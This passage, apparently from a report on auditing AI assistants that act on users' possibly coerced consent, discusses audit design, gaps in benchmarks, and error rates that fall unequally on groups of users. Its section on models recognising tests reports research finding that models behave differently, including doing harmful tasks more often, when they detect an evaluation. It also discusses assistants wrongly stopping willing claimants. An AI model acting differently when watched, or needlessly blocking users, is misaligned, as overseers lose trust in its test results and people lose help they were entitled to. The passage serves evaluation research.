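Later interviews are more informative if the interviewer is independent and the council has already decided the claim. The interviewer should ask separately what the claimant wanted at the time and whether she is glad now, and auditors could add a list experiment for people who are still nervous. The sample should include people whose agreement the assistant treated as doubtful, or auditors will miss cases where it delayed a willing claimant's rent. It should also include people who abandoned their claims, though they will be the hardest to find.

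The council could also randomly assign claimants to one of two versions of the request. If about the same proportion of unwilling people in each group are too afraid to say so, auditors can still tell which version produces fewer unwanted acts, even though they undercount those acts in both groups. But an audit finds unwanted acts only after they have happened.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

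The best-known test of whether assistants leave people in control is probably *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025). It scores 25 models on six behaviours. On average, they scored 24.2% for asking clarifying questions when a request lacked crucial information, although the four newest models scored between 62% and 81%. The 25 models averaged 39.2% for leaving important life decisions to the user, with developer averages ranging from 17.8% for xAI to 59.5% for Anthropic. The newest models in these results date from 2025.

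In each of these tests, a simulated user sends one message in English and the assistant replies once. The assistant never asks for anything that the user might be afraid to refuse. Human raters disagreed a good deal about which replies supported people's agency, which is a reason to score an assistant against what the user is known to want, where possible, instead of asking a judge whether it seemed respectful.

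Tests of manipulation examine whether an assistant changes people's minds. An unwilling claimant who says yes out of fear hasn't changed her mind, so an assistant could do well on such tests and still act on her yes. Tests of sycophancy measure how readily an assistant agrees with its users, even when they are wrong, so they don't cover users' agreement with the assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* adds that sycophancy is not a single behaviour, so one overall score can hide how an assistant acts in different situations.

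Developers' own rules could provide another standard. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether models followed the guidelines their developers had published, using each developer's model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. But even a perfect score would not protect a frightened claimant, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guidance on users' decisions covers her case.

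Ahmed and colleagues also found that model judges marked sensible answers wrong. OpenAI's guidelines allowed only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges penalised models for explaining how to perform CPR. A judge with a rule such as "respect the user's stated choice" might similarly penalise an assistant for telling a frightened claimant that providing her records is optional.

### Unequal errors

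An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. In the example, the follow-up question wrongly stops 10 of 99 willing claimants. If 20 of the 99 are writing in a second language, and six of the 10 people stopped are in that group, the system wrongly stops 30% of the second-language writers and only 5% of the others.

Matched pairs can show whether a claimant's writing style changes how the assistant interprets their agreement. Both claimants in a pair should have the same wish and face the same pressure, but one should write in full sentences and the other in stock phrases or single words. Some claimants should answer with help from a support worker, because an assistant that mistakes every helper for a controlling partner will keep stopping people who rely on help. Disabled people should help to write these cases and take part in the human study. Simulated users are a poor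 substitute for disabled participants, since Zhou and colleagues cite separate research on demographic disparities in such simulations.

Researchers also need to repeat the human study in each country where the assistant will operate. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded significantly differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A study needs about 200 willing people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that an assistant wrongly stops 20% of one group and 10% of another.

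### Models that recognise a test

An assistant might handle doubtful agreement carefully only when it recognises a test. Bose summarises earlier research in which models refused more often when they thought a prompt was an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the situation as unreal. Vijjini and colleagues got a similar change when they described the effect they were studying to GPT-5 and told the model not to show that effect. It then complied with no more than 0.3% of the harmful requests, whoever made them.

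Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. In Liu's benchmark, for example, every simulated user's Social Security number begins with 9, though no real number does. This sensibly avoids exposing anyone's identity, but a model that knows the rule could infer that the user is fictitious.

Testers can run the same cases with and without a label saying that they are a test. If the label changes what the assistant does, its good behaviour may depend on knowing that it is being tested. Even if the label makes no difference, the assistant may have recognised both versions as tests. A stronger check is to hide test claims among real ones. Council staff could submit claims as invented tenants whose wishes they had recorded beforehand, and auditors could compare how the assistant handles these and similar real claims. If it tells 95% of the invented tenants that their bank records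 are optional but only 60% of the real ones, its test score overstates how often real claimants are told.

### Results that would favour each position

These tests could strengthen or weaken each of the five positions:

- Taking a yes at its word would look better if few unwilling people agreed even when the assistant controlled their bonus, or if follow-up questions stopped willing people about as often as unwilling ones.
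- Discounting would gain support if facts such as an undecided claim or an overdue rent payment predicted which yeses conflict with people's private answers. An assistant that used those facts would also have to prevent many unwanted acts without wrongly doubting many people.
- Protections that agreement can't waive would have a stronger case if unwilling people kept agreeing however the assistant worded its request, and kept hiding their reluctance when an independent person asked. Willing people would also have to lose little from the limits.
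- Making refusal easy would do well if a rewritten request cut the number of unwilling people who agree from 90 in 100 to perhaps 40, while nearly all the willing ones still agreed. It would not be enough for people to report feeling freer, as the students with the phones did.
- Going by what people would endorse on reflection is the hardest to test, because someone who has given up on privacy may sincerely tell the private channel that she doesn't mind. Researchers could record the assistant's predictions, then give people full information, a safe alternative and several weeks to think. The position would gain support if the predictions matched people's later wishes better than their first answers did, including when the assistant had predicted that someone who said yes would come to regret it.
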